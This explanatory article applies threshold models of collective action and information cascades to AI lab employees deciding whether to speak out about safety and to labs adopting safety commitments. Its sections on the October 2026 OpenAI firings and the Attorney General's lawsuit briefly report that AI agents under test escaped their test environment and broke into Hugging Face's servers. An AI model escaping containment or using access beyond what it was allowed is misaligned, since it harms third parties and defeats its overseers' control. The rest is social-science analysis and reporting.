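# Threshold models of collective action applied to AI lab employees and safety commitments

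## What is a threshold model of collective action?

A threshold model of collective action describes mathematically how a group comes to act together, or fails to, when each member's choice depends on how many others have already acted. Sociologists and economists developed the main versions in the 1970s, using riots, strikes and changing neighborhoods as examples. The same reasoning applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. An employee worried about safety may be willing to sign an open letter with five hundred colleagues but not alone. A chief executive may accept a burdensome precaution only if competitors accept it too.

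Threshold models of collective action explain how two groups with nearly the same opinions can behave in opposite ways. For example, one workforce may walk out over a grievance while another, no happier on average, stays at work. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) argued in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that we can't safely infer from this difference that the people who walked out were angrier or had formed some new conviction. An observer could know what everyone in both workforces wanted and still be unable to say which would walk out without a model of how individual choices combine.

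### A crowd of 100

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter defined it as the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In his main example, a riot, the chance of arrest falls as the number of rioters grows, so someone who would never break a window alone might break one alongside fifty others. People who get a lot out of rioting, or have little to lose, have low thresholds. A few have a threshold of zero and will act even if nobody else has. Granovetter called them instigators, though "first movers" is more neutral. He gave a threshold of 100% to people who would not join under any circumstances.

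A person's threshold combines several influences on their decision into one number. A timid person who cares strongly about the cause can have the same threshold as a fearless person who cares only mildly, and the difference between them doesn't affect predictions of behavior. Those predictions depend on the threshold distribution, which is how many members of the group have each threshold.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. There is now one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. A chain like this, in which each act brings the count up to the next person's threshold, is called a cascade. It ends at an equilibrium, a level of participation (here, 100 people) at which nobody who has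 acted wants to stop and nobody else wants to join.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd's average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the equilibrium is one rioter. Although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds, Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals rioted in one square, while in the other "a demented troublemaker broke a window" in front of solid citizens.

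Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state a general test for whether a cascade will reach everyone in a group of N people. For every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails this test at L = 1 because only one person in it has a threshold of 1 or less.

In a more extreme comparison by the same authors, all 100 people have a threshold of 1. Everyone would join as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is much less willing on average, yet all of it riots. So average willingness can be a misleading guide to what a group will do, not just an incomplete one.

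### The rule and the diagonal

Counting heads works for a crowd with one person at each threshold. For a distribution of any other shape Granovetter gave a rule. Let time run in rounds, and let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by round t. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. F is a running total: it starts with the most willing people and adds in everyone else up to threshold x. If 60% of the group has acted by now, then the people who will have acted by the next round are exactly those with thresholds of 60% or less, and their share is F(60%). In general,

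r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

An equilibrium is a value that the rule leaves unchanged, so that r = F(r).

A graph of the model has the share of people who have acted on the horizontal axis and F, the share for whom that much participation is enough, on the vertical axis. The curve rises from left to right. The two shares are equal along the 45-degree diagonal, so every point where the curve meets the diagonal is an equilibrium. A reader can trace what a group will do by starting at its current participation, going up to the curve, sideways to the diagonal, and vertically to the curve again, then repeating the last two steps. In the lecture slides *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, the computer scientist Kearns (2018) teaches this procedure with attendance at seminars and volleyball games, where people turn up if they expect enough others to.

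Participation grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, because more people are willing to act than have acted. Where the curve lies below it, some of those who have acted would now prefer not to have, and participation shrinks if they can withdraw. If nobody has acted at the start, participation grows until it reaches the first point where the curve crosses the diagonal from above.

Equilibria differ in how well they survive a disturbance. *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986) gives the condition for stability. An equilibrium is stable where F cuts the diagonal from above, meaning that its slope there is less than 1. Suppose a group has settled at a stable equilibrium of 20% and a few extra people join by mistake, raising participation to 23%. The curve is below the diagonal at that point, so fewer than 23% are content to act, and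 participation falls back toward 20%. Where F cuts the diagonal from below, the equilibrium is unstable. A few extra participants make acting attractive to more people than have already acted, so participation keeps rising, while a small shortfall makes it keep falling. Kearns draws a case with stable equilibria at 0% and 100% and an unstable one at 50%, where everyone ends up taking part if the group starts at 51% and nobody does if it starts at 49%.

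The unstable equilibrium is therefore the tipping point. Granovetter and Soong, writing about shoppers who buy what others buy, noted that a seller could cut the price briefly, push sales past this point, and then raise the price again without losing the new customers. A temporary push can have a permanent effect if it is large enough to pass the tipping point. If it is too small, its effect disappears after it ends, at least where people can change their minds.

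The economist Schelling drew essentially the same diagram in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), five years before Granovetter's paper. He began with a magazine report of a hockey player who admitted that playing without a helmet was foolish and that he did it because the other players did. Schelling plotted the share of a population that would prefer to make a choice against the share making it, and compared the curve with the 45-degree line. He was studying cases in which people who choose separately end up worse off than if they had acted together. In some of these cases, a population is stuck at the worse of two equilibria because everyone is waiting for others to switch first. In his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, he developed the idea as critical mass, the number of participants beyond which participation sustains itself.

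Schelling and Granovetter used the same curve to answer slightly different questions. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling solved for all the equilibria a population could have and found that there may be several. Granovetter asked which equilibrium a group reaches if it starts with no one taking part. His question is more useful for a letter that no one has signed yet, and answering it shows how much the outcome can depend on a slight change in the group's makeup.

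### A small change in spread

A small change in thresholds can greatly change the outcome even without the altered crowd's carefully placed gap. Granovetter showed this using thresholds that follow a bell-shaped normal curve. He took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the average. As he increased it from a low value, the equilibrium number of rioters rose gradually to about 6. Then, at a standard deviation of approximately 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

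The table shows how this happens by applying the rule to two groups, one on each side of the critical value. Both groups have an average threshold of 25%, and both start with nobody having acted.

| Round | Share acting, standard deviation 12 | Share acting, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| 12 | 4.0% | almost 100% |

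In the first round, the groups differ by less than one person in a hundred. After four rounds, an observer would still see a handful of people acting in each group, and would have little reason to expect that participation had nearly stopped growing in one while everyone in the other would soon act.

On the graph, the curve for a group with a narrow spread meets the diagonal three times, at a low stable equilibrium, an unstable one somewhat above it, and a high stable one. As the spread widens, the low equilibrium and the unstable one move toward each other. At the critical value they merge at a point where the curve just touches the diagonal. Beyond that value both disappear, so nothing stops the process until it gets close to 100. Granovetter conceded that he had no obvious sociological reason to offer for so abrupt a change. Part of the intuition is that a wider spread produces more people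 with very low thresholds and more with very high ones, and the people with low thresholds affect the outcome first. As the spread increases further, the equilibrium declines toward 50, because half the group ends up with thresholds too high for any crowd to meet.

These examples probably overstate how sensitive real groups are, because they assume that people know their thresholds exactly and act the moment the count reaches them. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which a person near their threshold only becomes more likely to act, and so may act early or late. A small amount of this randomness let cascades continue past gaps that would otherwise have stopped them, so outcomes depended less on the exact makeup of the group and were easier to predict. It also allowed groups with no first mover to start by accident, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. Macy and Evtushenko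 still kept Granovetter's central point that a group can settle at a level of participation that doesn't match what its members want. A missing person at threshold 1 illustrates that point well but is a poor explanation of why a particular group of several thousand people stayed quiet.

### What the model takes for granted

The simple model assumes that people choose only between acting and not acting, that what each person stands to gain or lose by acting depends on how many others have acted, and that higher participation never makes anyone less willing to act. Real cases fit none of these assumptions perfectly. Granovetter mentioned cautious people who would join a riot at 50% participation but leave at 90%, fearing that so large a riot would bring reprisals. With enough such people, participation may never settle at a stable level.

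Thresholds also have to stay constant until the process finishes. A threshold is specific to a person and a situation, so it doesn't carry over from one riot to the next. If many police arrive, the risks change and so do the thresholds. But a change in behavior isn't evidence that a threshold has changed. A man who stands quietly at noon and throws stones at one o'clock may have been willing all along to throw stones once forty others did.

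People must also be able to see what others have done. Granovetter considered villagers who hide their use of birth control because they do not want neighbors to know they are among the few who use it. The number of users may have passed many other villagers' thresholds, but those villagers do not know this and so do not act. The basic model also assumes that everyone watches the whole group and weighs each member equally, although in practice a friend's example usually counts for more than a stranger's.

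Finally, a threshold model requires that people influence one another. Granovetter borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain. An event that moves many people at once, without any of them influencing the others, is called a common shock. To an outside observer, the response can look just like a fast cascade. Granovetter accepted that his model has in effect failed when nearly all thresholds are either 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's behavior then depends on anyone else's.

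### Why participation does not reveal opinion

If the model is even roughly right, the number of people who act is weak evidence about what the group thinks. Participation can be low even when support is very wide, as in the group whose members all have a threshold of 1. It can also be high when there is very little support. Granovetter cited interviews that the sociologist David Matza conducted with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it right to commit crimes or even particularly want to, but none could admit this to the others without losing status, so they went along. A threshold describes what a person will do, but not whether they approve of it or whether anyone is pleased with the result.

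Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose the thresholds in a city are spread evenly, with 1% of inhabitants at each value from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather there at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain no first mover. Another 14% would contain one first mover and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds would produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city would produce far more. A reporter who attributed the difference to how people felt on the day would be wrong, because the crowds differ only in who happened to be in them.

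Granovetter suggested estimating people's thresholds after the event from the order in which they acted, so that the 400th person to join is assigned a threshold of 399. He admitted that this is tautological as an explanation. It is also prone to error, because the 400th person to sign a letter may have had a threshold of zero and heard about the letter late.

### Lab employees and labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks across many fields. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) names staff at four of these companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as signatories of a July 2026 letter. Threshold models apply to frontier labs at two levels, which need separate treatment because the group members, the acts and the numbers all differ.

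At one level, the members are the employees. For them, acting can mean signing a public statement about safety, speaking out under their own names, refusing to do a piece of work, or resigning. Signing fits the model best. It is a yes-or-no choice, Schelling included petitions in his list of such choices, and everyone can see from the running total how many people have already signed. Speaking out is a matter of degree. A refusal may be known only to the employee and a manager, and then it cannot bring anyone else closer to their threshold. Resigning in protest is necessarily visible, as Schelling noted, and is much harder to take back than a signature. Because thresholds depend on the situation, the same employee will have a different one for each of these acts, so the number of signatures cannot be used to estimate how many people would refuse work or quit.

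Of Granovetter's own examples, strikes are the closest to collective action by AI lab employees. Striking is risky when few others do it, and he expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than teachers with tenure would.

At the other level, the members are the labs, and their leaders make the choices. A lab acts when it adopts a safety measure, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or when it publicly endorses one. It can endorse a measure by supporting a law or by making a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise about safety that no law requires it to make. A lab can endorse a measure without adopting it, as when a chief executive praises a precaution that the company has not taken.

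There are thousands of employees but only a handful of frontier labs. If there were five labs, each would count for 20% of the group, and F would be a step function with at most five steps. A smooth bell curve can't describe so small a group, and a single lab's threshold can decide the outcome. If each of the five would adopt a measure as soon as one other lab did, they would all keep waiting, like the eager crowd with no first mover.

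It is less clear that labs have thresholds in the required sense. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement signed by lab employees, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That could describe a lab that would slow down once enough rivals had, or one that would prefer to keep going however many rivals slowed, because their restraint would only increase its lead. Schelling separated these cases. In the first, a better equilibrium holds by itself once enough members have moved, and the only difficulty is getting there. The second is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the rest do. In that case, no number of labs slowing down would set off a cascade, and the group needs an enforceable agreement or some way to make each member's choice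 conditional on the choices of the others, such as a pledge that binds only if enough rivals sign it. While no lab has slowed down, the two situations look the same from outside.

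## What sets a lab employee's threshold?

An employee deciding whether to speak out about safety has to weigh what speaking would achieve against the risk of punishment. That risk usually falls as more colleagues speak, because a company can dismiss five people more easily than five hundred. Granovetter made the same argument about the risk of arrest in a riot, and simple algebra can turn it into a numerical threshold.

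Let v be the value the employee puts on speaking, L the loss if the company punishes them, and q(n) the chance of punishment when n others have already spoken. The expected cost of speaking is the loss multiplied by its probability, so the employee speaks if

v > L·q(n).

The threshold is the value of n at which the inequality first holds. Both v and L cover much more than money, and few people would do the calculation explicitly. But the inequality separates three things that can keep someone quiet, each affected by different events.

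### A worked example

Suppose that q(n) = 10/(10 + n). Someone who speaks alone then faces certain punishment, someone who joins ten others faces a chance of one half, and someone who joins 90 others faces a chance of one in ten. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Putting them into the inequality and rearranging shows that the employee speaks when

n > 10(L/v − 1).

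If the value of speaking is v = 1 and the loss is L = 5, the threshold is about 40. Halving the loss to 2.5 lowers the threshold to about 15. Doubling v instead would have the same effect, because only the ratio of L to v matters.

The 10 in the formula is roughly the largest number of people the company is willing to punish, so it would be higher for a harsher company. If 41 people speak and each has a 20% chance of punishment, the company will punish about eight of them. The expected number never exceeds ten, however many speak.

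| Illustrative case | v | L | Most people the company will punish | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Loss halved | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Value of speaking doubled | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Value of speaking halved | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Harsher company | 1 | 5 | 20 | 80 |

An employee for whom v is greater than L will speak even if punishment is certain, and is therefore a first mover.

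The formula holds v constant, a simplification that matters for large groups because the five-hundredth signature on a letter probably adds less than the fifth. If v falls as n rises, some employees will never speak, because they will find it too dangerous early on and pointless later.

### What an employee can lose

Lab employees get much of their pay in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Someone who loses the job usually loses whatever has not vested. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so the unvested part can be worth far more than a year's salary.

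Until May 2024, OpenAI put vested equity at risk too. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that month that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also shut former employees out of the periodic sales, their only way to turn that equity into cash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

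These terms did the most to silence people who would otherwise have had the lowest thresholds. Someone who has already resigned can't be dismissed, so their L is normally small, but the agreement made it large again. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign although he expected to give up equity that made up most of his family's wealth. His v exceeded a very large L, which is probably true of few people.

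For employees on work visas, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint pledge by researchers, notes that holders of the common H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. It cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Two colleagues with the same worries and pay may therefore have very different thresholds if only one is on a visa.

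Demand for AI researchers lowers their thresholds, because people who can easily change employers lose less by being out of work. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, were leaving to return to OpenAI. But only a few companies pay top rates for these researchers' skills, and a researcher known for talking to outsiders may find that the other labs are wary too.

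### What speaking is worth

Many employees doubt that speaking would change anything. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, describes a pattern across technology companies. Executives back a safety or ethics team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows. Some members go public, and the company disbands the team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. An employee who has watched this happen may reasonably put a low value on speaking. In the worked example, halving v raises the threshold from 40 to 90.

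OpenAI's retreat over its exit terms is a counterexample, since public criticism changed company policy in a few days. But that criticism concerned a specific clause that was easy to withdraw and hard to defend. Delaying a profitable model would cost the company far more, so an employee can't infer much from the exit-terms episode about whether a demand for delay would succeed.

An employee's threshold also depends on whether they believe that staying quiet preserves their influence. James Thomson, a former White House official, called this the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials who doubted the war kept quiet so that they would still have a hearing on some later, more important question. The argument is hard to refute on any single occasion, but it applies equally well to the next one, so someone can go on saving their influence until they leave.

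Employees can still have real influence inside a lab. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, had been working with board members and senior executives on commitments that would span several companies. In their letter about the dismissals, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni understood senior people at OpenAI to support this work. An employee in such a position has to subtract the influence they would lose from the good that speaking might do, and v may be negative.

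Other employees stay quiet because they don't share the concern. They may believe that their own work is harmless or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh its risks. Observers can't tell their silence from that of colleagues who are afraid to speak.

### Private views and public ones

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of what others might do or think. It is more specific than self-censorship because it involves giving a false impression of one's preference, for instance by applauding a plan one thinks is reckless. Silence also gives a false impression when others will take it for agreement.

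Kuran assumed that people choose their public position by weighing the discomfort of living a lie against the reward or punishment they expect from others, which depends on how many people publicly hold each view. A person's threshold is the size of the public opposition at which that discomfort outweighs what they stand to lose by joining. This adds to v a motive that a narrower calculation leaves out, because an employee may speak in order to stop pretending, even if they are sure that the company will take no notice.

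In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used the idea to explain why almost nobody, not even the dissidents, foresaw the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. Many people had privately turned against them but hid it, which helped persuade others that opposition was rare. People who falsify their preferences lower the number of opponents that others can see, so a group can be close to a cascade while every member believes it is far from one.

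The same explanation is too easy to apply to AI labs, because anyone who wants to believe in a silent majority can blame its silence on fear. Evidence of employees' private views has to come from elsewhere, such as surveys. The best-known survey, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, covered AI researchers in general, most of whom did not work at frontier labs. In it, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons, and 86% about AI-generated disinformation. Lab employees may be less worried because they chose the work, or more worried because they have seen unreleased models.

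Anonymous statements come closer to what is needed. About half of the current and former lab employees who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The anonymous signers held the view strongly enough to sign, but not strongly enough to let current or future employers know. They signed less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, so those terms were not the only thing keeping people quiet. Kokotajlo, a named signer, later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the risks of AI.

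None of this shows what share of lab employees are hiding a concern. The pledge proposal suggests a survey that would help by asking employees which promises they would be willing to make and what prevents them. Their answers would be better evidence of their thresholds than answers about how worried they are, which would reflect only their opinions.

### The SpaceX letter of 2022

In June 2022, employees of the rocket company SpaceX circulated an open letter calling the public behavior of its chief executive, Elon Musk, an embarrassment. The letter was not about AI, but its history offers unusual detail about who signs and who does not. According to a report by The Verge, which Space Today reproduced, organizers posted it in about ten chat channels and one email list. The letter's page had roughly 3,000 visitors and collected 404 signatures. It went offline after 32 hours, around the time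 SpaceX began firing people who had written or shared the letter. The company fired at least five.

One person involved told The Verge that many more employees had got in touch to say they would sign if they could afford to lose their jobs. These employees said they shared the signers' view and cited L as the obstacle. The account is secondhand and comes from someone with an interest in showing wide support. But the same source also said that the organizers' plan to leave printed copies around the production and food areas failed because nobody was brave enough to do it, even before the firings.

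SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, gave a different account of the pressure in an email to staff, writing that the campaign had left other employees feeling "uncomfortable, intimidated, and bullied" into backing something they did not believe (Hetzner 2022, *SpaceX has reportedly fired the employees behind the letter*). Two of the letter's writers denied pressing anyone. If Shotwell was right about some of the signers, they too were falsifying their preferences, in the opposite direction from the colleagues who were afraid to sign.

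The company punished the letter's organizers, not everyone who signed. Five dismissals among 404 signers would be a rate of just over 1%, but the risk was clearly much higher for anyone who wrote or distributed the letter. A single q(n) for the whole workforce hides this difference, which matters because a cascade needs people with very low thresholds to start it, and a company removes those people when it fires organizers.

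### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

The case at OpenAI is more ambiguous because the two sides disagree about what the company was punishing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired all three.

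Their accounts of the reasons differ. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He denied leaking any. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message.

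OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge, and METR declined to comment.

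Earlier dismissals at the company follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said that a memo he had sent the board about weak security was a major reason. In early 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Each case may have a different explanation, and an employee estimating q has to guess at all of them.

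Remaining employees' thresholds depend more on what they believe about the firings than on what actually happened. Those who accept OpenAI's explanation have no new reason to be afraid if they handle information carefully, while those who accept the researchers' explanation will think ordinary contact with outside evaluators has become dangerous. Many probably can't tell which explanation is right, and Korbak and colleagues argued that this was a harm in itself, because "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Neither side attributes the firings to signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees had done in July, so the firings are better evidence about the risk of talking to outsiders than about the risk of joining a petition.

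Wang urged her former colleagues to act, warning that the three would not be the last unless employees took a stand. The known response was mostly talk, well short of a joint refusal to work or a wave of resignations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described continuing controversy within the company a week after the news broke, and the researchers wrote their letter partly to answer rumors among staff. This limited response could mean that employees were afraid, believed the company, or were satisfied when its leaders endorsed the researchers' recommendations and repeated the promise to admit outside evaluators.

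### Deterrence or solidarity

Punishment can frighten people or anger them, and the inequality includes both effects. Suppose the firings convince an employee that the company will punish up to 20 people instead of ten. With v = 1 and L = 5, the threshold rises from 40 to 80. If anger at the firings also doubles v, the value of speaking, the threshold is instead 30, below the original 40. A two-thirds rise in v would leave the threshold at 40, so theory alone can't settle whether punishment deters people from speaking.

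In *Repression, Micromobilization, and Political Protest* (1990), the sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl reported that repression directly discouraged opponents of nuclear power in West Germany from protesting. It could also encourage protest indirectly, when people thought the repression was illegitimate and belonged to groups whose members supported one another. Political protesters don't lose their income by protesting, so the deterrent is probably stronger in a company.

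Legitimacy helps explain why the stated reason for a dismissal matters. SpaceX openly fired people over a letter, so employees who disliked the firings knew exactly what they were objecting to. Even so, the reaction one of them described to The Verge was resigned acceptance that people who did not fully agree with Musk would have to keep quiet or leave. When the reason for a dismissal is disputed, colleagues have less to rally around. They may become more cautious because the researchers' account could be right, yet hold back their anger because the company's could be. This uncertainty would raise q without raising v much.

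### What the law protects

Legal protection can lower L by giving a dismissed employee a remedy, and it can lower q by making retaliation costly for the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law written for frontier labs. It forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company has violated the law's safety requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The danger does not have to be illegal, which matters because much of what worries lab employees breaks no law.

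SB 53 also addresses disputes over why an employee was punished. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

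The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the engineers who might sign a letter. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR.

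A protected report may still achieve a good deal. The California Attorney General has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of ignoring or missing warning signs in the preceding weeks. An employee with evidence of such failings can give it to an office that is able to use it. But colleagues don't see a confidential report, so it doesn't add to n. SB 53 therefore makes it safer to inform the authorities but not much easier to start a cascade.

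Federal labor law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover a letter about AI's dangers to the public. Enforcement can also be slow. In January 2024, a year and a half after SpaceX fired eight employees over the Musk letter, officials at the National Labor Relations Board accused the company of firing them illegally. SpaceX responded by suing to have the board's structure declared unconstitutional.

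The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the country, whatever their role, and would stop companies from using employment agreements to waive that protection. Like SB 53, it is aimed at reports to officials and managers, not at public statements. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends.

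## How does one person's act move others?

When an employee signs an open letter about safety, a colleague who sees the name may become more willing to sign for three reasons: signing is now less dangerous, the signature is evidence that the worry is justified, and, because the list is public, the colleague knows that everyone else can see it too. Any of these could increase the number of signatures, but the reason affects whose signature matters, whether the signer needs to be named, and how easily support could collapse afterwards.

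### Safety in numbers

If each signature lowers the next signer's chance of punishment, as in the inequality for an employee's threshold, people who agreed with the letter from the start but feared punishment can join once enough others have signed.

A signer's protection from dismissal depends mainly on how many colleagues at the same employer also sign by name. OpenAI can't dismiss an engineer who works at Google, so a thousand signatures from other companies do little for a lone signer at OpenAI beyond making a dismissal more embarrassing.

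Safety in numbers also tends to entrench whatever a group is already doing. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reviewed the usual explanations for why people in a group behave alike, including punishment for deviating and payoffs that rise as more people make the same choice. They noted that both kinds of conformity become more robust as more people join, and that small shocks can't break them.

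At a lab, this would apply to silence as well as to protest. Suppose fear of dismissal keeps a thousand employees quiet. If a new test suggests that a model is somewhat more dangerous than they thought, that hardly changes what they expect to happen to the first person who speaks. Once several hundred have spoken, a threat from management may not change much either.

### Other people's choices as evidence

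Bikhchandani and his co-authors proposed the information cascade to explain a different pattern, in which nearly everyone behaves alike and then abruptly stops. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices because those choices seem better evidence than their own information. The model includes no fear of punishment or desire to fit in.

Suppose employees decide one at a time whether to sign a letter warning that their lab's next model is dangerous. Before anyone sees evidence, there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and everyone wants to sign only if it is. Each employee has one private piece of evidence, perhaps the result of an experiment, that correctly indicates whether the danger is real 70% of the time. Employees can see whether earlier colleagues signed, but not their evidence.

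The first employee has only their own evidence and follows it. The second can work out from the first's choice what that evidence was. If the second employee's own evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, the odds return to 50%, and the second employee chooses at random.

The first employee has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. If so, the second also chooses wrongly when their own evidence is misleading (30%), or when it is sound but they lose the coin toss (half of 70%, or 35%). The chance that both are wrong is therefore 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. Similar arithmetic gives the other figures in the table.

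| First two choices | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One signs and one declines | 21% | 21% |
| Both decline | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Suppose the third employee sees two signatures. That outcome is about three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the probability of danger rises from 50% to 75%. If the third employee's own evidence suggests that the model is safe, the probability falls only to 57%, because evidence that is right 70% of the time can't outweigh the two signatures. The third employee therefore signs whichever way their own evidence points, so nobody can learn anything from their signature. The fourth employee realizes this, is in the same position as the third, and signs too, as does everyone after that.

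If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. After ten people, the chance that no information cascade has begun is only about 0.04%. In the long run, the group settles on the right choice 75% of the time, however many employees there are. If 101 employees instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

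Silence influences others in the same way. If two respected engineers see a worrying test result and carry on working, a third who finds it alarming may conclude that they know something reassuring.

An information cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public announcement can break one even after millions of people have joined, and even if the announcement is less informative than one person's private evidence. They gave a New Mexico village as a possible example. By 1947, 60% of its 84 corn growers had adopted a high-yield hybrid, but two years later only 3% were using it because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. A letter that grew mainly through copying would be similarly vulnerable to one credible reassurance from the lab, no matter how many people had signed it.

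The order in which people choose also matters. If the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else will defer to them, and the group's choice will rest on one person's evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court. Its judges voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges committed themselves before they knew what the senior ones thought. Organizers use the opposite order when they launch a letter with its most distinguished signers.

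Open letters differ from the model in two other ways. Colleagues can talk, so they may learn each other's evidence instead of guessing it from choices, which should weaken copying. But a letter lists only the people who signed, and this could strengthen copying, because a reader might see forty names and not the two hundred people who read the letter and disagreed.

### An unexpected signature

The 70% model treats all signers alike, although people reading a letter often know something about who signed it. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, the political scientist Lohmann (1993) modeled a leader who takes a cue from the size of a protest. Some people, whom she called extremists, protest regardless of what they know, to influence the leader. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins stay at home. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough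 to protest when their information warrants it, so the leader discounts the extremists and changes policy only if the estimated number of active moderates is high enough.

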